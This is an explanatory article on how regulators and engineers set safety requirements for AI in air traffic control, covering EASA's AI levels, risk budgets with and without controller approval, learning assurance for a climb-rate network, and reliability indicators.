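# Safety requirements for AI in air traffic control: reliability, fallback plans and the risks of automatically implemented decisions

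## Air traffic control and the AI systems now entering it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in good order. Licensed controllers work in airport towers, approach units and en-route control centres, where they follow aircraft on surveillance displays and give instructions to pilots. The organisation that runs the service in an area, called the service provider, is accountable for safety there. Other staff work on flow management, planning from months to minutes in advance to keep demand within what controllers and airports can handle.

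Both groups have worked with computers for decades. Machine learning is newer, and it involves fitting a model to recorded traffic and weather instead of writing every rule by hand. EUROCONTROL's *Fly AI report* (2020), by a group of European aviation bodies, described AI as on trial in many places and increasingly in service. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management across Europe, hosted a meeting on 12 and 13 November 2026 to update that report, according to *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026). The systems closest to daily use make predictions or give advice, while those that would send instructions to aircraft on their own are still in planning or research.

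### One flight, from schedule to landing

Months before an airliner flies from Lisbon to Copenhagen, planners at EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which runs flow management for Europe, compare expected traffic with the capacity of airports and sectors. A sector is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team manages. Its capacity is a judgement about how many aircraft they can safely handle in a given period.

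Closer to the day of the flight, the airline files a flight plan. The Network Manager checks it against current airspace data, corrects it if necessary and distributes it, as EUROCONTROL explains in its guide for airlines. Computers use the plan to calculate a four-dimensional trajectory, the predicted path through the air plus the time at each point. They recalculate it when the airline changes the route or reports a delay, when an airport revises its taxi times, and when position reports show the aircraft off its predicted path. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) estimates that computers calculate roughly 300 million trajectories on a day with 30,000 flights, or 10,000 per flight, including the simulations that planners run.

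If these trajectories show too many aircraft in one sector over Belgium at ten o'clock, flow managers can route some flights around or beneath it. They can also regulate demand by giving flights later take-off times, in which case the airliner waits at its gate in Lisbon. Control centres also have their own flow desks, called flow management positions, whose staff make smaller adjustments shortly before departure or during the flight.

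After take-off, the controller of the sector an aircraft is in keeps it clear of others. The controller maintains separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. In en-route airspace, aircraft must commonly be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that aircraft will come too close if they stay on their present courses. The controller resolves it by issuing a clearance, which is an instruction or permission, for example to change level, heading or speed. The pilot reads the clearance back so that the controller can catch a mishearing.

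Most clearances still go by voice radio. The alternative is data link, which sends a text message to the cockpit for the pilot to accept or refuse. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, expects voice to stop being the main channel, and its *Automation roadmap* assigns routine tasks to exchanges between machines. Data link matters for AI because a program connected to it can send a heading directly to the aircraft, without a controller having to read it from a screen and speak it.

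Two safety nets exist for conflicts that planning and control have missed, though neither can manage traffic. On the ground, conflict alert software projects radar tracks ahead, typically by two minutes or less, and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. On board, the collision-avoidance system exchanges signals directly with equipment on nearby aircraft. In roughly the last half minute before a possible collision, it displays an order to climb or descend. Pilots must follow that order even when it contradicts the controller, because there is no time to discuss it.

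Near Copenhagen, approach controllers merge the airliner into a line of arrivals and set the gap to the aircraft in front. The tower controller then clears it to land.

### What an error costs

A mistake in flow management usually causes delay. If a forecast overstates demand in a sector, for example, flights are held at their gates unnecessarily. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026) for June records 3,086,222 minutes of flow-management delay in a month with 35,133 flights a day, or just under three minutes per flight. This delay has many causes, and forecasting errors will account for little of it.

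The opposite mistake, understating demand, is more serious because it lets too many aircraft reach the sector. The aircraft count alone can also mislead, because ten aircraft on parallel tracks are easier to manage than six whose paths cross. *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution*, a project summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, notes that even in sectors operating below their declared capacity, complexity varies from moment to moment and drives workload. An overload reduces the safety margin but does not by itself put two aircraft on a collision course, and staff can still respond to it. A supervisor can split the sector between two teams, and flow staff can stop further departures.

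Separation errors leave far less time for correction. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If a clearance puts them at the same level when they are 40 miles apart, the controller and pilots have two and a half minutes to notice the error, decide on a correction, transmit it and turn. They have only 19 seconds left once the aircraft are 5 miles apart.

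The two activities have begun to overlap. According to CORDIS, the ASTRA project is building a tool for flow desks that predicts areas of complex traffic up to an hour ahead and suggests how to resolve them by changing the route, level or timing of particular aircraft. These suggestions end as clearances to flights in the air. The safety engineer therefore has to look at what the output does to an aircraft and how soon, whichever desk uses the software.

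### Current uses and how far they have got

**Flow prediction** is in use. Ryan (2026) reported in November, in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, that the planning tool SMART now covers all 22 en-route centres in the United States. In Europe, Razvan Bucuroiu, who headed EUROCONTROL's airspace capacity division, told a conference that a machine-learning model had predicted traffic patterns well from earlier flights, including unscheduled ones. FlightGlobal reported that he gave the example of traffic surges at airports near film festivals and sporting events.

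Predicting traffic complexity is harder than predicting traffic numbers, and is still being researched. By August 2024, ASTRA had reached only technology readiness level 2 of 9, which means its concept had been worked out. A tool for the same task has since reached real-time validation (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026, *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*), but it is still some distance from use in a working control centre.

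AI-based **trajectory prediction** was being tested at the last stage that EASA documents. Predicted trajectories are least accurate during climb and descent. Two aircraft of the same type can climb at quite different rates, depending on weight, weather and how the airline flies them. EUROCONTROL trained a deep neural network to estimate those rates, using weather records and almost three years of European flights, from January 2018 to September 2020. The network replaces one software component, and the rest of the trajectory calculation stays conventional. The safety requirements EASA describes include an evaluation on real flight plans before operational use.

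**Landing spacing** is closer to the task of keeping aircraft separated. Controllers traditionally space arrivals by distance, to keep each aircraft out of the turbulent wake of the one in front. In a strong headwind, aircraft cover the ground more slowly, so the same distance takes longer to fly and the runway receives fewer landings per hour. Spacing by time avoids this loss. Controllers can't convert seconds into miles for every pair of aircraft and every wind, so software does this and draws two marks on the approach display. One shows the minimum distance that must remain when the leading aircraft reaches the runway. The other adds room because the gap shrinks when the leading aircraft slows down before the one behind it. Machine-learning models predict how long each aircraft will take to fly the final miles and how uncertain that prediction is.

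EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network*, a set of slides from 2024, describes COAST, a service that supplies each airport with models built from its own flight and weather data rather than a single finished product. The service provider must then carry out a local safety assessment. COAST is more accurately described as "available, airport by airport" than as "in service". Although the software only draws marks on a screen, EASA lists wake encounters, runway collisions and mid-air collisions as hazards.

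In **conflict detection and resolution**, controllers already use detection aids daily, and these need not contain any AI, while resolution by AI is still being researched. The clearest statement of a service provider's plans comes from EUROCONTROL's control centre at Maastricht, which handles the upper airspace that the Lisbon flight would cross. Its present aids only detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned system that would show the controller all conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. The factsheet refers to automation throughout but never to machine learning, and SESAR JU holds that simple tasks can be highly automated without AI.

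Other projects explore similar uses on paper and in simulators. SafeTeam (2023) defined a digital assistant for the routine tasks of en-route controllers, CODA (2024) described a scenario in which a controller delegates conflict resolution to an AI, and researchers have begun testing AI agents on exercises from controller training. In late 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* listed concrete uses of AI in air traffic management, including flow management and conflict detection and resolution. The list covers what developers are working on, not necessarily what controllers already have.

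### EASA's levels of AI

Regulators have to describe how much an AI system does by itself before they can decide how much evidence it needs. EASA sorts AI systems into levels, using a scheme from its AI roadmap, the second version of which it published in May 2023. It separates the levels by authority, defined as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a further issue of the guidance that extends to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation authorities that September includes Level 0.

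| Level | What the AI does | Human authority | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not applicable | Automatic processing of archived trajectories for statistics |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | Learned climb and descent rates in a trajectory |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Full | The second spacing mark on final approach |
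| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Full | The controller picks a solution and the system sends the clearance by data link |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | The system resolves routine conflicts while the controller watches and can step in on each |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override when alerted | Limited | A quiet night sector where an alarm summons the controller |
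| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A sector with no controller |

The examples at 1A and 1B come from EASA, and the others are illustrations. Illustrations are necessary from Level 2 upwards because, in March 2024, EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 case outside research. It made up a virtual co-pilot to test its guidance.

A system's level is fixed and reflects the most the system can ever do. A Maastricht-style system that advises by day and acts by night would keep its night-time level around the clock, if it contained a learned component at all. EASA also tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. Its own worked examples are less strict. In one, Boeing's automatic taxiing system reads a clearance back to the ground controller without asking the pilot, which EASA acknowledges is Level 2B behaviour. The example still rates the system 2A, on the grounds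 that one or a few features of a higher level should not decide the rating. This is an awkward precedent for air traffic control, because controllers use the readback to check that the crew has understood, and here the readback may not come from the crew.

### Who has to act before a decision takes effect

For safety purposes a simpler distinction often does more work than the levels, and it turns on what happens if the controller does nothing.

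When a controller must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect, the output is an advisory, a proposal on a screen. If the controller is busy or doubtful and does not approve it, the aircraft continues on its last clearance, which may itself be a problem if the advisory was meant to resolve a conflict.

When a person can veto a system's decision, the decision goes ahead unless someone stops it, whether the controller has examined it and agreed or has been looking at another part of the screen. How useful the veto is depends on how much time there is to use it. A flow manager may have most of an hour to cancel a reroute, but a controller who objects to a turn after the pilot has accepted it must issue a second clearance to an aircraft that is already turning.

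When nobody reviews a decision in real time, it takes effect and people learn of it later from a log or an alarm. This is how Level 3B works, and also Level 3A for routine decisions, since the person at Level 3A steps in only when alerted.

Automatic implementation means carrying out an AI decision without prior approval, whether a person can veto the decision or nobody reviews it. Level 1 systems ordinarily require prior approval, while Level 2B systems ordinarily act subject to a veto. EASA's Level 2A includes both systems that carry out a person's choice and systems that make a choice a person may override. An applicant who states only "Level 2A" therefore has not specified whether a clearance can reach an aircraft before a controller has agreed to it.

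Prior approval can also cover less than it seems to. The flow manager who approves a regulation sees a sector count that depends partly on climb rates from a neural network. No one looks at these rates, because there are 300 million trajectories a day. EASA rates the network Level 1A because it suggests no action, but acknowledges that either a human or a machine may make decisions based on its trajectories.

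## From a tolerable accident rate to requirements on a learned component

Safety engineers start with a tolerable accident rate for air traffic as a whole and work backwards to the software. They list the situations that could lead to an accident and give each a share of that rate. From that share they work out how often a component may fail and how much evidence its developer has to produce. The method is much older than machine learning, and most of it also applies to neural networks, with the main change being in the evidence.

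### Target levels of safety

A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that an authority will accept, usually per flight hour. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets it at fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, as Campos and Marques (2016) report in *On a dimensionless alternative to the ICAO target level of safety*. In en-route airspace the limit applies separately to vertical, sideways and along-track separation, so the total can reach 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Campos and Marques calculate the probability of collision from the separation between aircraft and the accuracy of their positions, so more accurate positions can raise capacity at the same level of safety.

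*Quantitative Safety Levels* gives a ceiling for European air traffic management of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, from which states and service providers derive national and local targets. The figure is close to ICAO's total but covers different events. ICAO's target covers collisions in the air, whatever the cause. The European target counts only accidents that air traffic management directly causes, but it includes other kinds, such as collisions on the runway. Specialists have found "directly causes" hard to define, because a change on the ground can also alter what happens on the flight deck.

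If each flight spends 1.66 hours in the air, a year of European traffic at the June 2026 level comes to about 21 million flight hours. At that volume, the European ceiling equals roughly one accident every three years.

### Hazards and severity classes

A hazard is a condition in the air traffic system that could lead to harm, such as two aircraft cleared to the same level on crossing routes. Analysts classify each hazard by the severity of its worst credible effect. ESARR 4, the EUROCONTROL safety requirement behind the European target, has five severity classes, from class 1 (accidents) to class 5 (no immediate effect on safety).

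Milder effects are allowed to happen more often. European service providers have used multipliers of 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 for classes 2, 3 and 4, and have assumed 100 hazards per air traffic unit. The table applies those assumptions to the European ceiling.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Multiplier | Limit for one hazard, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident, such as a mid-air collision | 1 | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
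| 2 | Aircraft pass at less than half the minimum separation, and neither controller nor crew is fully in control | 1,000 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | The same loss of separation with the situation under control, or a smaller one without full control | 10,000 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | Extra workload, or a small loss of separation from which staff can readily recover | 1,000,000 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ |

The figure of 100 hazards is a bookkeeping assumption. An analyst who split one hazard into two would double its allowance, so the scheme works only if everyone describes hazards in similar detail. *Quantitative Safety Levels* still favours numbers for a practical reason, because without them states and organisations differ over how often an event in a given class may occur.

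### Stopping, visible errors and hidden errors

If an AI that proposes clearances to resolve conflicts stops working, the aircraft continue on their last clearances and the controller works unaided. In light traffic this adds workload, which belongs in class 4. The effect is worse if the sector has accepted more aircraft than the controller can handle without the AI.

If the AI proposes a wrong clearance and the controller notices, the outcome is similar, except that the controller has also spent time reading and rejecting the proposal, which matters when a possible collision is two and a half minutes away.

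If the clearance is wrong and nobody notices, the aircraft fly it. Only the safety nets remain, and the effect can reach class 1.

Engineers therefore need separate requirements for how often the AI may stop, what share of its errors a person or a runtime monitor must catch, and how often an error may get through. These requirements trade off, because an AI that withholds its output in unfamiliar traffic will stop more often but mislead less often. That is usually a good trade when class 4 effects are allowed to happen a million times as often as accidents. A second server protects against a stop, but if it runs the same model on the same data, it will repeat every wrong clearance.

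### A worked risk budget

The following budget is for clearances that are wrong in a dangerous way. Its numbers are illustrative.

Accident rate = AI error rate × chance that the controller misses the error × chance that the ground safety net fails × chance that onboard collision avoidance fails × chance that the flight paths meet

| | Controller approves each clearance | Automatic implementation, nobody checks |
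|---|---|---|
| Tolerable accident rate, per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Controller misses the error | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ground safety net fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Onboard collision avoidance fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flight paths meet | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Permitted AI error rate, per flight hour** | **10⁻⁴** | **10⁻⁶** |

With the controller's check, the four chances multiply to 10⁻⁵. Dividing the budget by that product gives 10⁻⁴, or at most one dangerous AI error per 10,000 flight hours. Without the check, the limit is one per million flight hours. A sector that averages ten aircraft around the clock accumulates 10,000 flight hours in about six weeks and a million in just over 11 years.

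Both columns describe the same AI, but its failure rate must be a hundred times lower in the second because the service provider has removed a barrier. Proving this lower rate also takes far more test hours.

With a veto, the permitted rate falls somewhere in between. If a supervising controller stops half of the wrong clearances in time, the permitted rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, only twice the rate without supervision. In September 2026, EASA applied similar reasoning to AI tools in aviation organisations. In its view, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity.

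### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the barriers' chances of failure is correct only if each barrier is as likely to work after the earlier ones have failed as it was before. This may not be true when barriers rely on the same data. An aircraft's transponder reports its altitude both to the ground and to the collision-avoidance equipment on nearby aircraft. If that altitude is wrong, the AI may choose an unsafe clearance, the controller's display will show nothing wrong, and the safety nets on the ground and in the aircraft may both fail to give a proper warning.

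Suppose that one AI error in 100 has a cause that also defeats the controller and both safety nets. The accident rate is then about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the budget, even though the AI still makes only one error in 10,000 hours. If the proportion is one error in 1,000, the rate is 11 times the budget, and at one in 10,000 it is still twice the budget.

Shared assumptions cause the same problem. Some conflict alert software assumes that a climbing aircraft will stop at the cleared level stored in the ground system. If an AI stores one level and transmits a higher one, the software predicts a level-off that will not happen and gives no early alert. A controller who checks the AI's proposals with a detection aid has a similar problem if the aid uses the same predicted trajectories as the AI.

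A second, separately built network may not solve this, because both networks may make the same errors. EASA advises particular care with such duplication and suggests checking that the errors are uncorrelated. Two networks that each err once in 1,000 cases would err together once in a million if their errors were independent. If they were trained on the same recorded traffic and share a tenth of their errors, they err together once in 10,000. It is safer to measure how often barriers fail together, for example by feeding them all the same corrupted data, and to include that figure in the budget.

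### Assurance levels

EASA explains that aviation safety assessments treat hardware as the part that fails at random. A mistake in conventional software is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers assess how carefully developers built the software and how thoroughly they checked it. They do not normally measure its error rate to show that it stays within a permitted limit.

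The assurance level determines how careful developers must be. Ground systems have software assurance levels (SWALs) from 1, the strictest, to 4. A related ground scale runs from AL 1 to AL 6, and airborne systems have development assurance levels that start at A. The level depends on the severity of the worst effect and on how likely a software failure is to cause it. Removing the controller's approval makes a failure more likely to cause that effect, which can require a stricter assurance level as well as a lower error rate.

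A learned component needs both an assurance level and a failure probability. EASA wants developers to choose performance measures from which they can conservatively estimate the probability of each failure, but it acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, shows the same difficulty. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. A network that is outside its tolerance in one case in 200 is incorrect by the first description, and is acceptable only if the rest of the system can absorb the errors.

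In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially refuse learned components at the strictest levels: SWAL 1 and 2, AL 1 to 3, and levels A and B on aircraft. It also barred developers from reducing the level of items inside a learned component and excluded models that keep learning in service. These limits matter most for automatic conflict resolution. A resolver that would be SWAL 3 with a controller approving every clearance could become SWAL 2 without that approval, and EASA would then not accept it.

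Developers can respond by changing the system's design. EASA allows different levels for different learned components in one system, and a conventional checker held to a stricter level could screen a learned component's output before it reaches the aircraft.

### Why line-by-line tracing fails

Developers of conventional safety software link every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code to a requirement. They then run tests and look for code that no test has reached, since that code may do something the requirements don't call for.

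Neither technique reveals much about a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training, and people cannot identify a requirement by reading them. Coverage tests reveal little because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One test flight could give 100 percent coverage of a climb-rate network without showing how the network handles a different aircraft type. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from requirements to data as the basis of development.

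EASA's answer is learning assurance, a planned body of evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model performs well enough on cases it did not learn from. EASA keeps conventional engineering for the rest of the system. The usual development process is drawn as a V, with requirements and design down one side and verification up the other. Learning assurance adds another V to make a W. In the first half of the W, developers define and collect the data they need, train the model and verify it. In the second half, they convert the trained model into software for the operational computer and verify it again.

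### The climb-rate network: what could go wrong

The method can be applied to EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network, for example. EASA lists the users of the resulting trajectories as airline dispatchers, en-route and tower controllers, local flow staff and the Network Manager's tactical team. The hazard depends on who uses a wrong trajectory and for what.

If the network stops, the old calculation can take over, provided the Network Manager has kept it. A range check can easily catch an absurd output, such as a laden airliner climbing at 9,000 feet a minute, but a plausible wrong rate is harder to catch. If the network predicts 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft manages 1,500, the aircraft falls more than four minutes behind the prediction between 10,000 and 35,000 feet. At 420 knots that is 29 nautical miles, enough to put it in a different sector from the one the flow manager expected.

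A sector overload usually requires several flights to be misplaced in the same direction. If 40 flights enter in an hour and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of a serious error, the chance of five or more such errors is about two in a million. But the flights share a weather forecast, and air that is warmer than forecast slows many climbs at once. Treating the errors as independent in a safety case would therefore greatly understate the chance of an overload.

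A control centre that used the same trajectory to detect conflicts would face a different hazard, because one bad climb rate could hide a conflict. It could not simply reuse the analysis made for flow management. Under European rules, an organisation that provides air traffic services must assess whether a change is safe. Other providers, such as the Network Manager, carry out a safety support assessment, which shows that the system behaves as specified and only as specified. If the specification requires only good average accuracy, the Network Manager can meet it even if predictions for flights into one sector remain poor.

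EASA sets out a sequence for getting from test results to requirements. With invented numbers, it might run as follows for climb rates:

1. The developer defines the network's inputs and outputs, along with the conventional processing before and after it.
2. The developer defines a failure, here a prediction more than 500 feet a minute out.
3. On test flights, 0.8 percent of predictions fail.
4. A margin of 0.2 percentage points for flights unlike those in the test brings the estimate to 1 percent.
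5. A conventional range check after the network catches half of the failures, which leaves 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200.
6. The developer looks for the conditions in which errors gather. If most concern one rare aircraft type, the old calculation can keep that type.

The final requirements then include the error limit, the range check and the excluded aircraft type.

### The climb-rate network: learning assurance

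The developer has to state the network's **operational design domain**, the conditions in which it should work. For climb rates, these might include aircraft type, altitude, temperature, wind and route length, each with a range. Ranges can depend on one another, as maximum altitude depends on aircraft type. EASA wants experts on both the operation and the model to review the ranges. It also distinguishes the domain of the learned component from that of the whole system, which can be wider. The trajectory service has to handle every aircraft that files a flight plan. If the network covers only types with enough recorded flights, the system needs another way to handle the rest.

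**Data requirements.** EASA asks for evidence of where the data came from, how accurate they are, whether anything has corrupted them and whether they fit the period of intended use. The last requirement is a problem for this network because the final months of its training records fall in the 2020 pandemic, when many airliners flew nearly empty and so climbed faster than full ones. Keeping those months gives the model more examples of lightly loaded aircraft, but overrepresents them compared with normal traffic.

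Developers then divide the records into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model and a test set for the final check. The test set must not contain any data point from the other two. Flight records can satisfy this rule while the test still almost repeats the training data, for example when one radar position from a climb goes into the training set and the next, recorded a few seconds later, goes into the test set. It therefore makes sense to keep all data from a flight, and preferably from a whole day, in the same set. If poor test results lead developers to change the data or the training, they may also need a new test set.

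**Completeness.** One method in EASA's guidance divides the domain into boxes and counts the data in each. Eight conditions with ten ranges each give 100 million boxes. At 30,000 flights a day, almost three years of training records contain about 30 million flights, so most boxes would be empty, though some represent impossible combinations. For verification, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of conditions, which in this example means an achievable 2,800 combinations. However, this testing can still miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a heavy aircraft of an older type in very warm air.

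EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to find practical methods for this and related problems. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the project's final report, says the project assessed methods and tools on complex aviation cases and proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process. On completeness, EASA concludes from the project that developers need several methods, applied case by case, and a good deal of expert judgement.

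**Generalisation.** A model generalises if it performs about as well on new flights as on those it learned from. EASA calls the difference between the two error rates the generalisation gap and asks for a bound on it, with a stated probability that the bound holds. One formula from statistical learning theory is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, d is a measure of the model's complexity called the VC dimension, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a fairly small network with d = 100,000, 25 million examples and δ = 0.001, the gap is below 0.16. The developer could then promise only that the error rate in service will be within 16 percentage points of the rate in training. A promise of one tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.7 trillion examples, far more than the number of flights available.

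EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models. It also accepts bounds derived from a large separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Both kinds of bound cover only the average error over flights like those in the data. If an aircraft type makes up 0.5 percent of traffic and the network gets every climb by that type wrong, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point.

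**Stability and robustness.** EASA separates several checks. Developers slightly change the training data or the random starting values and see whether training still produces much the same model. They also add small disturbances to the trained model's inputs to check that its output doesn't change too much. For example, a forecast that is one degree warmer should not change a climb prediction by 500 feet a minute. Finally, they test extreme conditions, inputs from outside the design domain, and inputs chosen to provoke errors. Mathematical proof can rule out some sudden changes in the output, but so far only near particular inputs.

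**Implementation.** Once training ends, developers freeze the model and convert it for the operational computer. Conversion can change results, for instance if the new software rounds numbers differently. EASA therefore wants developers to rerun the test set on the converted model and explain any difference. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checks on individual software or hardware items cannot establish whether the converted model still matches the trained one. Developers have to compare the two models after integration.

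### Landing spacing as a contrast

The tool that helps controllers space arrivals goes through the same process, but its risk budget is quite different. One wrong mark on an approach display can put an aircraft in another's wake, whereas a misplaced climb usually has to coincide with others to overload a sector. There are also fewer barriers, because conflict alert and onboard collision avoidance warn of approaching aircraft, not turbulence. If the controller follows a wrong mark, the remaining protection is mostly the crew and the chance that the wake is not in the aircraft's path.

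The spacing also depends on the tool's estimate of its own uncertainty. EASA separates uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty caused by randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, which can never be fully removed. Developers address missing knowledge through learning assurance and must allow for randomness in the design.

An error in the model's uncertainty estimate can do harm even when the average prediction is right. Suppose the model gives a standard deviation of 5 seconds for an aircraft's flying time, and the tool adds a buffer of three standard deviations, or 15 seconds. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the buffer is too small in about 1 landing in 740. If the true standard deviation is 7 seconds, it is too small in about 1 in 62. The controller can compare the gap with the mark for the minimum distance and may notice the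 problem. But that mark also depends on wind data, and a bad wind measurement could shift both marks together.

Test results from one airport are weak evidence for another with different winds, runways and aircraft. EASA warns that a model trained for one design domain may perform poorly in another, and asks for an impact assessment before reuse. EUROCONTROL's decision to build models for each airport in its COAST service is consistent with this warning, but it means repeating much of the assurance work each time.

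### Proposed Issue 03 and the net safety benefit

EASA put Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance out for comment in June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 AI, symbolic AI (which reasons from stated knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error). Like the previous issue, it is not binding.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes the aim as keeping uncertainty bounded and managed, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. It treats the operational design domain as a substitute for tracing each output to a rule, which developers cannot do for such a system. They can instead show that the output arose within conditions for which they have evidence.

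The essay also describes a new credit for "net safety benefit", which may lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The credit is unavailable for the most catastrophic failure conditions, it cannot take the level below a set floor, and an EASA board decides whether to grant it. This is a considerable change from the 2024 guidance, which ruled out reductions inside learned components.

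There is a sound argument for the credit. Certification has traditionally counted only the harm a failure could do. If a conflict resolver prevents three accidents for every one it causes, strict assurance rules that keep it out of service for years would lead to more deaths. But the credit can become circular. The benefit exists only if the AI works as well as its developer expects, and assurance is the evidence that it does. Requiring less of that evidence because of the expected benefit assumes part of what the developer has to prove. The credit is easier to defend if the benefit has been measured. The essay mentions one possible source of data, "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real traffic. Even then, a lower average accident rate would not make a hidden error less dangerous when it occurs.

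### The industry standard

EASA's guidance sets objectives but leaves open many of the methods for meeting them. Industry expects to fill this gap with a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. By August 2025, after SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the target had moved to June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

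The August 2025 draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It applies up to SWAL 2 and AL 3 for ground systems and level C for aircraft. The aircraft limit matches EASA's 2024 limit, but the ground limit is one level more demanding than EASA would initially accept. EASA could therefore refuse a SWAL 2 air traffic function even if its developer had followed the draft.

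Regulators have reservations too. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard may come too late for its rulemaking and insists that the standard continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic management. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the standard concentrates more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants direct evidence of a model's expected error, its sensitivity to changed inputs and the completeness of its data. It has agreed on such evidence for one modest airborne function, a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising levels to pilots. Evidence about the process and direct evidence about the model are both useful, since a careful process can still produce a poor model and a poor model can score well on unrepresentative tests.

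The draft does not cover human factors, including the probability that a controller misses an error, which changed the worked budget a hundredfold. A separate EUROCAE report on human factors is also due at the end of 2026. Reports on use cases and on the gaps for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so developers of conflict resolvers that learn by trial and error in a simulator will wait longer for a standard that covers their method.

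## Measuring reliability: indicators and the evidence they need

A limit of one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours, or one per million if no controller approves the clearances, helps only if someone can show that the AI meets it. Engineers do this with reliability indicators, often called key performance indicators (KPIs). Every indicator misses some problems, so a service provider needs several.

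### What each indicator counts

| Indicator | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Hours working ÷ hours needed | Whether the lost time came in one outage or thousands |
| Continuity | Chance that a function working at the start of a task works until its end. For random failures, e^(−task length ÷ mean time between failures) | Wrong outputs from a function that keeps running |
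| Integrity | Wrong outputs that no person or monitor flags in time ÷ flight hours | Errors that later reviews also overlook |
| Missed-conflict rate | Conflicts without an alert ÷ all conflicts | How close the aircraft would have come |
| False-alert rate | Alerts on pairs not in conflict ÷ all pairs not in conflict | The share of alerts that are false |
| Warning time | Time of predicted loss of separation − time of alert | Conflicts that never produced an alert |
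| Calibration | Stated probability − observed frequency, for forecasts with the same stated probability | Whether the forecasts tell one case from another |
| Losses of separation | Losses ÷ flight hours | Risky situations that happened to end well |
| Robustness | Error rate with degraded inputs − error rate with good inputs | Faults that nobody thought to test |
| Fallback rate | Changes to fallback ÷ operating hours | Occasions when staff should have changed to fallback but did not |
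| Override rate | Outputs that a controller rejects or changes ÷ outputs offered | Wrong outputs that the controller accepted |

Two systems with the same availability can interrupt a controller's work at very different rates. A system that breaks down once a year for almost nine hours and one that drops out for 10 seconds in every 10,000 are both available 99.9 percent of the time. If a controller hands over 15-minute tasks, the first system will fail during about one task in 35,000, and the second during about one in 12.

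Missed conflicts are hard to count in live traffic because controllers resolve most conflicts long before separation is lost. Two aircraft recorded passing 8 miles apart might have passed 3 miles apart if the controller had not turned one of them. Analysts have to recalculate the flight path without that turn, so any error in their trajectory prediction carries over into the missed-conflict rate.

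Average warning time can rise even when a detector gets worse. If the detector stops finding the most difficult conflicts, which it used to find late, those conflicts drop out of the average. A safer measure is the share of all conflicts that trigger an alert at least, say, two minutes ahead, with missed conflicts counted as failures.

Calibration has a similar weakness. If one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict, a program that gives every pair a probability of 0.1 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which pairs are in conflict.

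Even an exact override rate is ambiguous. A rate of 2 percent could mean that controllers caught every bad proposal, or that they rejected good proposals out of habit and accepted the bad ones. Someone has to review a sample of both accepted and rejected proposals to find out which.

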